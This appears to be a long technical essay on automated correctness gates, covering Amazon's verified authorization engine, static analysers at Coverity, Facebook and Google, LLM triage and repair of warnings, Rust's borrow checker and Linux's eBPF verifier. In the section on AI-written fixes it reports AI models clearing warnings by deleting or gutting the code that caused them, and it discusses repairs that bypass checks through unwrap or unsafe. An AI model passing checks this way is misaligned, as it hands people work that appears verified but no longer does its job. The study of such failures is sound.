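As output grows, the amount of proof a gate requires depends on whether the output arrives as separate components or as one larger system. If proof size grows with the square of specification size, five components with specifications of the old size need five times as much proof, while one system with a specification five times as long needs 25 times as much. Splitting a specification of size s into n equal, independent parts reduces the total from ks² to n × k(s/n)², which is ks²/n. Ten parts would need a tenth of the proof, plus a proof that the parts work together, which can be hard. The saving would be much smaller for a microkernel, because its pieces depend heavily on one another.

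When a system has five times as much specification, people have five times as much to read, but whoever writes the proof has 25 times as much to write. When proofs had to be written by people with doctorates, that increase ended most plans for verifying large systems. If an AI writes the proof, the 25-fold increase is in computation, and the work left for people grows only with the specification. This assumes that the pattern found in hand-written proofs from three projects also holds for proofs found by solvers or language models, which the study didn't test.

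### Amazon replaces a working engine

seL4 had no existing users to disappoint. The authorization engine of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a great many. It reads the policies that customers write and decides whether to allow each request for their data. More than 200 services rely on it, and they call it a billion times a second.

By 2019, Amazon no longer had enough confidence to make complex changes to its authorization engine, despite unit tests, several rounds of code review, a central security team and outside penetration testers. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years building a verified replacement that had to behave exactly like the original, as they describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*.

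Amazon's team wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They didn't try to verify the existing Java code because the tools for Java had trouble with features it used. In Dafny, the programmer attaches conditions to each piece of code, and Dafny turns these into logical formulas for an automatic solver. When the solver can't complete a proof, the programmer supplies hints or parts of the proof by hand.

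The specification was a program, written for clarity rather than speed. One part decides whether a text matches a pattern such as "photo-*.jpg". The specification does this in about ten lines, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the length of the text. The production version's running time grows only with the square of the length. It is 220 lines long, and 111 of those lines exist only to help the verifier. Dafny proves that the two versions agree on every pattern and every text. De Moura recommends this arrangement for AI-written code.

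The engine has 2,751 lines of implementation, 11,570 of specification and proof, and 1,557 that describe the Java libraries it uses. That is about five lines of specification and proof per line of code. The ratio is far lower than seL4's because the solver fills in routine steps that the seL4 team wrote out.

Proving also took less than a third of the effort. Specification, proof and implementation together took one third, a new compiler from Dafny to Java took another, and testing took the last. The team needed its own compiler because the standard one produced Java that was slow and hard to read, and the engineers who would operate the engine were not Dafny experts. With readable Java, they could review the new engine themselves, which Chakarov and colleagues consider crucial to the decision to launch. De Millo and colleagues were right that trust would depend on people reading something,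 but at Amazon the engineers read the code and relied on a machine to check the proof.

### Finding the mistakes in the specification

The team wrote an early version of the specification in another language so that they could run it. This version took about two months and 1,100 lines. Two months is short compared with four years, as Kleppmann would expect. But 1,100 lines is more than a third of the length of the finished implementation, which gives some support to the 1979 critics' claim that real specifications are of the same order of size as the programs.

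Checking whether the specification was right took much longer. The team generated artificial policies and requests, ran them through both the old engine and the specification, and found 13 differences. It also proved 52 properties the specification should have, including that a denial in any policy overrides every permission.

Engineers then used shadow testing, running the new engine beside the old one on live requests and comparing the answers. They began in 2023 with 0.1% of the samples and worked up to all of them. The tests exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by the specification rather than the proofs or the tools. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the proofs simple, assuming that nobody could need them in a system where changes take seconds to spread. The old engine kept the milliseconds, and they occasionally changed the decision.

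The proof could not have exposed this error, because the specification and the new code left out the same thing. De Millo and colleagues had this situation in mind when they asked for independent sources. Amazon had such a source in the old engine, and the eighth version of the new engine agreed with it on 10¹⁵ requests before the launch in early 2024. The old engine ran as the shadow for a month after the launch, and no differences appeared. A team writing something for the first time has no such reference, so it has to think of omissions like the missing milliseconds on its own.

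### Proofs that break for no good reason

Amazon's gate had a serious problem with false rejections. A solver searches for a proof by trial and error, so a harmless change elsewhere in the code, or a new version of a tool, can alter the search and make it fail. Engineers call proofs that fail this way brittle. As the project grew, most changes broke at least one proof. Sometimes nobody could merge new code until someone had repaired the proofs, and deployments were delayed by up to 14 days.

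So Maurer was too optimistic, at least about proofs that depend on a solver. The pessimistic forecast from 1979 was also wrong, since the team had to repair individual proofs but never had to start again. Still, a two-week delay is long enough to make people want a waiver.

Amazon responded by moving all verification to a shared cloud service, which gave every engineer the same tools. It also ran the checks in parallel, which cut the wait from 30 minutes to under 10, and began to measure how brittle the proofs were. The solver runs several times with different random starting points, and if the work it needs varies a lot between runs, the proof is likely to break soon. Reviewers see these measurements with each proposed change, and the system blocks changes that would make the proofs much less stable.

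The third remedy was to rewrite the worst proofs so that less was left to the solver. By default, Dafny gives the solver the contents of every definition, including many irrelevant ones. The team hid most definitions and revealed each one only where the proof needed it. In the module that processes text, lines of proof rose from 300 to 1,100, but the solver's work on the brittle parts fell by a factor of about 100. Brittle checks in the project dropped from 41 to 4.

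None of these steps let through code that the gate would have rightly rejected, and one of them added a new requirement. This is good evidence for the optimists, because the gate became easier to use while its standard rose. But the remedy took a lot of work by specialists at a company that employs some of Dafny's developers, and it made the proof text in one module almost four times as long.

### Faster code because of the proof

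The engineers also used live traffic to find where the new engine was slow. They removed repeated calculations, wrote specialised versions of library routines and stopped copying data that would not change. Each time, they proved that the optimised code still met the same specification before deploying it, and they observed no wrong decisions caused by an optimisation.

An optimisation doesn't change the specification, so it leaves people with almost no work to do, as with the verified zlib library. A new feature takes more work because people have to agree on a new specification, but the team can prove that this specification preserves existing behaviour before anyone writes the code. If most of the growth in AI-written changes were optimisations, a gate like this could check far more of them without more reviewers.

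The new engine answers about three times as fast as the old one. On four busy services, the time within which 99% of requests finish fell by 83%. Some of that gain came from rewriting a ten-year-old program, and a rewrite without proofs might have been just as fast. But Amazon had been unable to convince itself that such changes were safe to deploy, and the proofs removed much of that doubt. The engineers are reporting their own success, but the engine makes a billion decisions a second, and customers would have noticed if those decisions were going wrong.

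### Why so few teams do this

Kleppmann attributed the rarity of verified software to the work of writing proofs. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, adds the work of maintaining formal models. Amazon's tools reduced that maintenance. Many developers in the same code base are not familiar with formal methods, according to HCSS's *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, the abstract of a conference talk on the project, so the readable Java also helped with a shortage of skills.

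AI mainly reduces the effort of writing proofs. Lean (2026) reports a 39,000-line formal development that took 27 working days with AI help, against an estimated five to six months without it. Better tools do less to raise a proof's value. Amazon could justify four years of work because hundreds of services depend on a few thousand lines of code, and a mistake there could expose customers' data. Most business software has fewer services depending on it, and its definition of correct behaviour is less stable.

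Even for authorization, people don't always choose the strictest gate. Some of the engineers behind the verified engine also worked on Cedar, a newer language for access policies. Cedar's developers proved the important properties of a model written in Lean and wrote the production code separately in Rust. The proofs cover every input to the model, but only random tests check that the Rust code matches it. Chakarov and colleagues point out that their method for the verified engine gives higher assurance, but Cedar's developers could write ordinary Rust without a special compiler and ship optimisations without proving each one first.

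## Static analysis at Coverity, Facebook and Google

The proofs for seL4 and for Amazon's authorization engine each cover a few thousand lines of code and took specialists years. Static analysers, which examine source code without running it and report likely faults, spread much further. Coverity (2011), which sold one, counted more than 1,100 customers and 100,000 users by mid-2011.

Nobody has to write a specification first, because the analyser looks for operations that are wrong in almost any program, such as using memory after releasing it. Somebody still has to decide whether each report describes a real fault.

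### Why a sound checker rejects some good code

Suppose a program fills in a memory address only when a setting called "debug" is on, and later uses that address only when "debug" is on. The program is correct, but many checkers merge their information about the two cases where the code paths rejoin. They then record only that the address may be empty, so a sound checker of this kind has to reject the later use. To accept it, the checker would have to follow every combination of choices separately, and 30 independent yes-or-no choices make more than a billion combinations.

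Greater precision reduces false rejections but can't eliminate them. Take any program P that contains no division, and write a second program that runs P and then divides by zero. The second program is free of the error exactly when P never finishes. A checker that always gave an answer, caught every such error and never rejected a correct program could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. An automatic checker for arbitrary code must therefore reject some good programs or miss some bad ones.

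### Coverity's choice to miss bugs

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) explains that Coverity chose to let its product miss some bugs. The product skipped code that caused many false alarms or was hard to analyse, sometimes whole files, so it could never guarantee that a program was free of a given kind of error. In return, it could find serious bugs within hours in millions of lines of code that Coverity's engineers had never seen.

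Even so, people tended to ignore the tool when more than 30% of its reports were false, and Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its established checks. The extra reading doesn't explain why people ignored it, since a user reads 1.25 reports for each real bug at 20% and about 1.43 at 30%, which is only 14% more.

Bessey and colleagues describe how users lost trust in Coverity's reports. Users labelled reports they didn't understand as false, and each dismissal made the next one easier, even when the report was right. One programmer insisted that C lets a program write one place past the end of an array, which it doesn't. In response, Coverity dropped some analyses because their results were hard to explain, and for many years it had no checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time. Those errors were "not too difficult" to find but hard to explain to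 many users.

Customers also resisted improvements to the tool, because managers wanted the number of errors to fall over time and a better checker reported more of them. At one company, version 2.4 found about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about 1,200 of them. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious, because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and because the old version had missed so many errors.

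Some customers never upgraded the tool, and others refused to upgrade shortly before a release. Refusing before a release was most common at companies that used the tool to gate releases, although that is when finding more bugs matters most. Their refusal makes sense because a thousand new errors in a blocking check can stop a release that was otherwise ready. Keeping the old version keeps the gate as strict as it was when a deadline is near.

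Coverity also tried to keep the change in reported errors below 5% per release and banned randomised methods, which can give different answers on the same code. Amazon's engineers had the kind of instability that Coverity was avoiding, since their solver-based proofs broke after harmless changes, but their method gave them a proof.

Many customers with more than about 1,000 errors recorded the existing ones and fixed only new ones. This narrows the check, but there is a reasonable case for it because changing code that has worked for years can break it. Bessey and colleagues acknowledge that all of this comes from one vendor's experience, and their 30% figure is a rule of thumb.

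### Facebook moves its reports to code review

Facebook's Infer uses techniques close to those of program verification. At first it ran every night on the company's whole Android code base. Its developers reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the engineers who seemed best placed to fix them. They believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, yet engineers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review, and engineers fixed over 70% of what it reported. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) states that the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same in both cases.

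Facebook's engineers gave two explanations. Someone who gets a report about old code has to put aside their current problem and reconstruct another one, whereas during code review they are already thinking about the code. A report made during review also goes to whoever proposed the change, who probably caused the fault. A bug from an overnight list may go to someone who has never worked on that code, and the person who wrote it may have left the company.

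The overnight trial and the reports at code review differed in more than timing. The trial covered few issues and included old code, while the reports at code review concerned only new faults. Google later found that developers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in use, where testing and review had removed many of the serious ones. Some of Infer's improvement may therefore come from reporting more important bugs, though timing still seems to account for much of it.

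Infer had to be fast to be used in code review. It summarises what each procedure requires and what it may return, then uses the summary wherever other code calls that procedure. After a change, it can reuse the summaries of everything the change didn't affect. This cut the average run to about 15 minutes, while a run on a whole app could take more than an hour. The summaries also let Infer trace faults through long chains of steps, including one fault in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that ran through 61 steps and several procedures.

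In 2016, Facebook's Infer team began work on a tool to prove that Java programs have no data races. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. The team planned to launch the tool in another year, but Facebook's Android engineers were about to split the app's work across several threads and needed help sooner. So the team gave up on proving that a program has no races and built RacerD, a faster tool that looks for races and aims to report only real ones.

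RacerD was very useful. Engineers fixed more than 2,500 of its reports in the year to March 2018, and one of them said the conversion "would not have been tenable" without Infer. Over that year, Facebook observed only three Android data races that the tool had missed, all caused by mistakes in the analyser. But this record covers only races that somebody noticed, while a proof would also have covered any that went unnoticed.

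Facebook kept a blocking check for security. Its analyser Zoncolan follows untrusted input through more than 100 million lines of code to places where it could do harm. The most reliable kinds of report go straight to the engineer who wrote the change. Less certain ones go to a security engineer on call, who can block the change, and the rest go on a list that security staff examine after the merge. In six months, Zoncolan prevented 211 severe issues in proposed changes and found another 122 in existing code. Having an expert confirm each report before blocking avoids most false rejections, but that expert has limited time. If AI multiplied the number of changes, either the queue would grow or more reports would wait until after the merge.

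### Google's limit on unwelcome reports

Google tried three times to get its engineers to use FindBugs, an analyser for Java, and failed each time, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018). The first attempt, in 2006, was a dashboard that few engineers visited. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings and reviewed 3,954 of them, but fixed only 640. The third attempt put the warnings into code review, where engineers lost trust in the tool because of false alarms and inconsistent personal settings.

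Google then redefined a false alarm as any report after which the developer takes no positive action, and called this an "effective false positive". A correct report counts as one if nobody understands it, but a mistaken report that leads someone to tidy the code doesn't. In code review, Google allows a check up to 10% effective false positives, a figure that Sadowski and colleagues admit they chose somewhat arbitrarily.

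Each report in code review has a "Not useful" button, which files a complaint with the check's owners. If the number of clicks exceeds 10% of the number of requests for a fix, Google turns the check off until its owners improve it. It has rarely removed a check permanently. In early 2018, reviewers asked for fixes more than 5,000 times a day, and people clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day.

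Google sometimes responded to complaints by improving a check's message and leaving the check itself unchanged. One check flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week somebody reported that the check was wrong, but it was right every time. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the developer had used another. The complaints stopped after Google added the placeholder rule to the message.

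The 10% rule gives people power over the checks that constrain them, and it measures their annoyance better than the harm a check prevents. The result also depends on whose clicks are counted. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis of Integration Test Failures at Google* (2026) describes an AI tool that explains failed tests and had to meet the same limit. Its "unhelpful" rate was 5.8%, well under the limit, but 436 of the 517 clicks were reviewers asking code authors to fix something. Of the 81 authors who rated the tool, 30 (37%) found it unhelpful. Dissatisfied people may be more likely to click than satisfied ones, so neither figure reliably measures quality.

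Google is much stricter about compiler checks, which stop the build. It made these checks errors because it had found that developers ignored compiler warnings. Each check must be easy to understand and fix, must concern correctness rather than style, and must produce no effective false positives. A check starts blocking new cases only after the team has searched the whole code base, generated fixes for every existing case and sent them to the owners for approval. One of these checks would have stopped the date-formatting mistake that caused a large outage at Twitter.

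### Better tools or lower demands

The optimists can point to changes that made checks more useful without weakening them. The pessimists can answer that none of these tools guaranteed that a program was free of the bugs it looked for, and that most reports were only advice. The main changes fall on both sides:

| Change | Where | Effect on what the check demands |
|---|---|---|
| Report during code review instead of overnight | Facebook | None |
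| Explain a confusing report better | Google | None |
| Attach a suggested fix | Google | None |
| Fix existing cases, then block new ones | Google | Stricter |
| Skip code that is hard to analyse | Coverity | Bugs there go unreported |
| Drop checks that users can't follow | Coverity | Whole kinds of bug go unreported |
| Stop trying to prove the absence of races | Facebook | No guarantee |
| Exempt errors already in the code | Coverity's customers | Old bugs remain |
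| Let authors ignore a report | Facebook and Google | Known bugs can ship |
| Switch off an unpopular check | Google | No check until it returns |

Whether a tool had to be loosened before people would adopt it depends on how strict it was at the start. RacerD is the clearest case of loosening, because its team had planned a proof and dropped it to meet colleagues' needs. Coverity's product started without a guarantee, and even an unsound tool raised the standard for code that no tool had checked before. The product still demanded far less than formal verification does.

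Infer's higher fix rate shows that engineers can ignore a check that is inconvenient to act on, even when most of its reports are right. It doesn't show that they would have accepted a sound version that reported every possible fault, even with well-timed reports. Google's compiler checks were both strict and widely adopted, but mostly because they looked for simple patterns that a tool can recognise without mistakes. Rust's borrow checker and Linux's eBPF verifier are harder tests of whether strict gates can stay usable, because they stayed mandatory while rejecting some good code.

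Advisory checks can also weaken gradually. Developers often silence individual warnings with a note in the code, which amounts to a small waiver. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) cites evidence that 50.8% of these notes no longer silence anything because the code has changed. These leftover notes may hide a real vulnerability later.

### AI triage of warnings

Language models offer a way round Coverity's choice. An analyser can report everything suspicious, and a model can discard the false alarms before anyone sees them. This could help Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, where an analyser must scan every code change before it joins the shared code base and people review every alarm. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 of these alarms, of which 328 were false. A reviewer needs about ten minutes per alarm, and a second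 reviewer checks each one that the first considers false.

The best methods, which combined a language model with static analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but also discarded 12% to 25% of the real bugs. With the version that kept the most bugs, the reviewers' work on this set would fall from about 127 hours to 22, but they would never see about 13 of the 105 real bugs. This would appear as a large improvement in the load model, even though the gate would let through bugs that it used to stop.

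Newer models haven't removed the problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that a single run can confirm a fault by triggering it, but dismissing a warning means claiming that no possible run can trigger it. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs to trigger suspected flaws, and a validity check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm. A program that triggers a flaw and passes the check is strong evidence that the flaw is real, but failing to trigger a flaw doesn't show that the code is safe.

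A warning about a real bug can look false. In an Android sound driver, a loop can write past the end of a list with 16 places, even though the code checks just before the loop that the requested count is no more than 16. The count is a 64-bit number that can be negative, and the value −(2³² − 17) passes the check but becomes 17 when the program stores it in 32 bits. Both an AI filter and human reviewers had missed the bug.

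Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, dismisses a warning only if a sound analyser proves the error impossible. Analysing the whole Linux kernel this precisely would be impractical, so the analyser instead checks a small program, written by a language model, that sets up only the code around the warning. In that program, the relevant numbers must range over every value their type allows, and automatic checks confirm that the suspicious code still runs.

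Li and colleagues tried this on 200 warnings, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. EVIDENT, using GPT-5.5, dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the bugs. When the same model made the decision itself, it dismissed 123 to 127 false alarms but also 11 to 18 bugs. Instructing it to be especially careful about real bugs reduced the number of bugs one system dismissed from 18 to 11.

EVIDENT left people 98 warnings to read, compared with 58 to 66 for the other systems. At Tencent's ten minutes per review, the difference is about six hours, which is little extra work to avoid missing at least 11 bugs. However, the checks on the small program are not a proof, and 40 bugs are too few to rule out occasional misses. A system that missed 7% of bugs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 40.

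### AI-written fixes

Static analysis tools suggested fixes before coding agents existed. Facebook's *Getafix* learned fixes for Infer's reports from engineers' past changes, and by 2018 programmers at Google were applying about 3,000 automatic fixes a day. Agents can now handle many more kinds of warning. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) tested an agent on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, which produced plausible fixes for 968, at about four minutes each. An older rule-based tool could attempt only 62. People inspected a sample of 291 warnings and judged 86.3% of the fixes correct.

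The remaining errors still take people's time. At Meta, Facebook's parent company, a repair agent proposed nearly 1,600 changes for failed tests in three months, according to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025). Engineers accepted 25.5% of them, so they had to look at about four proposals for each one they used. Newer agents probably do better, but human review still reduces the time a fix saves.

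Clear reports help agents as well as people. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests and had three AI models repair them. The largest model succeeded in 45% of runs on its own, and in 93% when a checker gave it the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. A mid-sized model with the checker's reports succeeded in 90%, at about a fifth of the cost of the largest model working alone. Wynter's company sells the checker, but a separate program scored the repairs.

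Agents can also clear a warning by removing the feature that caused it. In 44 of its 125 unaided runs, the largest model cleared the defect by removing or gutting what the pull request had added, usually a new file. It never did this when given the checker's reports, but it did so in 17 runs when Wynter turned off the part of the checker that flags missing files. Similarly, an encoder that copies its input unchanged passes its specification. A repair loop therefore needs a requirement that the work still does its job.

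Automation is also changing code review, the stage at which Infer's reports were most effective. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system in which a language model helps decide which changes are safe enough to merge without human review. No colleague discusses those changes, so an advisory comment on one may go unread. The finding then has an effect only if an agent acts on it or the check blocks the change.

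## Two mandatory checkers: Rust's borrow checker and Linux's eBPF verifier

Rust is an alternative to C and C++ for low-level programming, and its compiler runs the borrow checker on every program. Linux runs the eBPF verifier on small programs that users want to load into the running kernel. Programmers can dismiss a comment from Infer, but they can't dismiss a rejection from either of these checkers. Both have always rejected some correct code, and both now handle far more code than they did at first. If friction were enough to make people loosen a gate, they should have loosened these two.

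### Ownership and borrowing

A C program can free memory and then keep using the old address, a mistake attackers can exploit. Rust rules this out before the program runs. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any moment, a value may have many references that only read it or a single one that can change it, but not both.

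The borrow checker is right to reject this program:

```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

Here `first` refers to the first number in a list. If the list has no room for a fourth number, the program adds it by moving the list elsewhere and releasing the old memory. The last line would then read memory that no longer belongs to the list.

Early versions of Rust also rejected this one:

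```
let mut x = 5;
let y = &x;
let z = &mut x;
```

Nothing uses `y` after the second line, so changing `x` through `z` is harmless. Rust's official guide, in *Non-lexical lifetimes*, says the code "is fine, but the borrow checker could not handle it". The old checker assumed that a borrow lasted until the end of the block of code in which `y` appeared, even if nothing used `y` again.

The design proposal *RFC 2094* replaced blocks with the control-flow graph, a map of the orders in which a program's steps can run. Under the new rule, a borrow lasts only while a later step might use the reference. The checker works out this stretch for each reference and reports an error if a conflicting change falls inside it. In the three-line program, the stretch for `y` ends before `z` appears, so the compiler accepts the program. In the list program, the final line uses `first` after the list has changed,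 so the compiler still rejects it.

This removed false rejections without weakening the guarantee, because a reference that is never used again can't expose a program to released or altered memory. Rust 1.31 introduced the new rule for programs written in the 2018 edition of the language, and version 1.36 extended it to the earlier edition. A related change let the checker accept `vec.push(vec.len())`, which adds a list's length to the list. Its rejection had puzzled beginners and annoyed experts.

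The borrow checker still rejects some safe patterns, and *RFC 2094* lists several in an appendix. Programmers often work around these rejections by keeping objects in a list and referring to each one by its position, which the borrow checker doesn't track. If the list changes, a position can refer to the wrong object. A false rejection can therefore push people towards code in which the checker catches fewer mistakes. Rust's developers are working on a more precise algorithm, Polonius, and *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026) presents a version of it with a proof.

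The error messages improved along with the rule. For the three-line program, the old message marked where each borrow began and where the first one ended, at the closing bracket of the block. Messages now point to the later use that causes the conflict, which is usually the line the programmer has to move or change. For many errors, the compiler also suggests an edit, such as copying a value instead of borrowing it.

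### Google's figures for Android

Google has been moving new low-level code in Android from C++ to Rust. In the first three quarters of 2025, its own engineers added slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++.

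At the C and C++ rate, 5 million lines would contain about 5,000 such vulnerabilities. The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code. But even if people found another hundred in the Rust code, its density would still be about 50 times lower. The one known case was in an `unsafe` block, which marks code where the programmer may do things the compiler can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

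At Google, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. These figures give some support to de Moura's claim that verification can be the faster route, although the borrow checker proves much less than he has in mind.

Google tried to make the comparison fair by matching changes of similar size and counting only its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. But it didn't assign the work at random. Teams may choose Rust for new, self-contained components, which are easier to change than old C++ code, and the engineers who took up Rust early may be unusually careful. Vander Stoep only speculates that growing expertise explains why review times improved between 2023 and 2024. Such factors could easily explain a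 25% difference in review time, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of several thousand times in vulnerability density.

The measurements also leave out the time authors spend satisfying the borrow checker before they send a change for review. Some of the work saved in review may therefore have shifted to authors. That shift would still help where reviewers are the bottleneck, and more so if the author is a machine.

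The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities across Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Google was also using sandboxing, static analysis and hardened memory allocation to limit such flaws, so the drop isn't due to Rust alone.

### AI repair of compile errors

AI models used to have unusual trouble writing Rust that compiled. *PROBE* (2026), which tested older and mostly small models, found that Rust had the highest share of generated code that didn't compile. It suggests that the models had seen too little Rust in training. Much of the trouble had nothing to do with borrowing. In *Unreliable in Practice* (2026), 20.5% of the Rust compile errors were missing imports, where a program uses a library without declaring it.

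As recently as 2024, a specialised tool repaired ownership errors better than several language models. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes the tool, Rust-Lancet, which edits the code, recompiles it and checks that the program's output hasn't changed. It repaired a large majority of 160 real ownership errors, introduced no incorrect fixes and also did better than the compiler's own suggestions.

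*C-to-Rust Fallacy* (2026) tested tools that translate C programs into Rust and found compile errors in every tool's output, most often mismatched types. A repair loop, in which a language model read the errors and revised the code, brought a 94% improvement for one of the tools within four rounds. *Generative Compilation* (2026) provides feedback earlier, while the model is still writing the code.

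A program that compiles may still not do what the programmer wanted. One of the repairs in *C-to-Rust Fallacy* replaced faulty uses of optional values with a call to `unwrap`, which gets the value if there is one and stops the program if there isn't. The repaired program compiles and stays memory-safe, but it may now halt in use. *ComBench* (2026), which isn't limited to Rust, found that code from 12 models compiled more often than it preserved its intended behavior.

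*AkiraRust* (2026) measured performance on a related task, repairing Rust programs that compile but can misuse memory when they run. The test cases came from Miri, a tool that runs a program and reports such misuse. General-purpose models such as GPT-5, used directly, typically produced repairs with the right behaviour in only 25–50% of cases. Models released since then are probably better, although passing a memory-error checker does not directly require a repair to preserve the program's behaviour.

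An author, human or AI, can also bypass the borrow checker with an `unsafe` block or a raw pointer, a plain memory address that the borrow checker doesn't track. Such a repair is worse than the compile rate suggests, but it is easy to detect and much easier to search for than a weakened specification. Accessing memory through a raw pointer also requires the word `unsafe`, and a project can set the compiler to reject every file that contains it.

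### How Linux admits programs to its kernel

eBPF adds small programs to a running Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic, measure performance or watch for attacks. A mistake in the kernel can crash the whole machine, so a verifier checks each program before it loads. According to *Rex*, by Jia, Qin and colleagues, the verifier must establish that the program uses only memory it is allowed to use, gives back what it borrows from the kernel (such as locks), stays within a small stack and finishes. If it can't, the kernel refuses to load the program.

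The verifier follows the possible paths through the code rather than running it on sample inputs. For each register, a slot that holds one number, it records the range of possible values and the value of any bit that is certain. Suppose a number lies between 0 and 15 and the program tests whether it is greater than 10. The verifier follows one path with the range 11 to 15 and another with the range 0 to 10. When the program uses the number to access memory, every value in the range must give an address inside the permitted area.

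### From 4,096 instructions to a million

For years an eBPF program could contain at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier stopped after examining a total of 131,072 instructions across all paths through the program. A short program with many branches could reach the second limit, since 17 yes-or-no choices in a row create 131,072 paths unless the verifier can merge some of them.

In March 2019 the kernel developer Alexei Starovoitov proposed raising both limits to one million for privileged users. The message that accompanied the change, *bpf* (Starovoitov, 2019), describes how people had worked around the existing limits. Some wrote scripts that compiled a program, tried to load it, and reduced the work it did until the verifier accepted it. Others split one program into pieces and chained them with tail calls, which let one eBPF program hand over to another, up to 32 times in a row.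 Adding instructions sometimes made the verifier accept a program, and removing them sometimes made it reject one.

The change was possible because the verifier had become much faster. It could now examine a million instructions in a tenth of a second on a typical machine, whereas specially constructed programs had previously taken several seconds to check. The old limits existed largely to keep checking time short, so the change mostly reflected better checking, and every path still had to pass the same safety tests.

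The new limit also allowed programs to run far longer inside the kernel. Without loops, an accepted program could run at most 4,096 instructions under the old limit before it finished or handed over to another program. But a chain of 33 full-sized programs could already run about 135,000 instructions, so the old limit restricted run time less than it appeared to. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) notes that the kernel still limits unprivileged users to 4,096.

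The verifier also used to reject loops, so programmers copied the body of a loop as many times as they needed it to run. Since Linux 5.3, also released in 2019, the verifier has accepted loops that it can follow to the end within the limit. This didn't weaken the check, because programs still have to finish.

The method is crude, however. As the Linux news site LWN explains in *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, the verifier still works through a simple loop one turn at a time and can hit the limit for no good reason. A loop of 100 instructions that runs 20,000 times amounts to two million instructions, even if every turn is alike. In work presented in 2026, Zingerman derives a formula for the loop instead. If a counter i starts at 0 and rises by 1 each turn, while an address p rises by 8, then after k turns

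i = k and p = p₀ + 8k.

If the loop runs while i is below 128, p can be at most p₀ + 1,016 inside it. The verifier could then check the memory access for all 128 iterations at once.

### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

More instructions don't help when the verifier's description of a program is too coarse. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give a clear example. A program has 800 bytes of space and writes two records into it, one after the other. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The program allows the second record the remaining 800 − u bytes, so it ends at byte

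u + (800 − u) = 800

at the latest, whatever u is. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each number. It records that the second write starts somewhere from 0 to 800 and has a length from 0 to 800, and adds the two ranges to get 0 to 1,600. Since 1,600 is past the end of the space, it rejects the program. It has no way to record that a larger start always means a smaller length.

Jia and colleagues searched for the effects of such rejections in Cilium, Aya and Katran, three popular eBPF projects, and found 72 changes made to get a safe program past the verifier. In 27 cases, developers broke up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In 22, they got the compiler to produce instructions that the verifier would accept, and in 15 they rearranged the code so that the verifier could keep track of a value. Nine dealt with bugs in the verifier. The search started from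 keywords in the projects' histories, so the results don't measure what share of all programs have such problems.

The changes could be drastic. BMC, an eBPF program that speeds up a widely used data cache, was designed to have two parts, but its developers had to split it into seven. In Cilium, the compiler used a 32-bit instruction to copy an address, so the verifier treated the address as an ordinary number. The developers replaced the original line of C with hand-written machine-level instructions.

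Rust programmers have an easier time partly because the borrow checker runs inside the compiler and can refer to the code they wrote. The eBPF verifier receives only the compiler's output, so its log describes instructions the programmer never wrote. The log also reports where the check failed, which may be far from where the verifier lost the information it needed to pass the program. Language models have the same difficulty, repairing few rejections on the first attempt from the raw log and more when a tool shows them where that information was lost.

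### Flaws in the verifier

The verifier has grown with every kernel release because new eBPF features need new checks. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that nobody had comprehensively examined whether the verifier's guarantees were sound, and that the rate of change made this harder to do.

Some flaws in the verifier cause false rejections. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) traces one family of these flaws, which had troubled Linux for more than three years. The verifier keeps five descriptions of each register, four ranges and one record of the bits, and they can contradict each other. Suppose the bits show that a number is exactly 15, while one of the ranges gives only 0 to 15. When the program tested whether the number was at most 10, an older version of the verifier looked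 only at the range, so it followed an impossible path on which the number was both 15 and at most 10.

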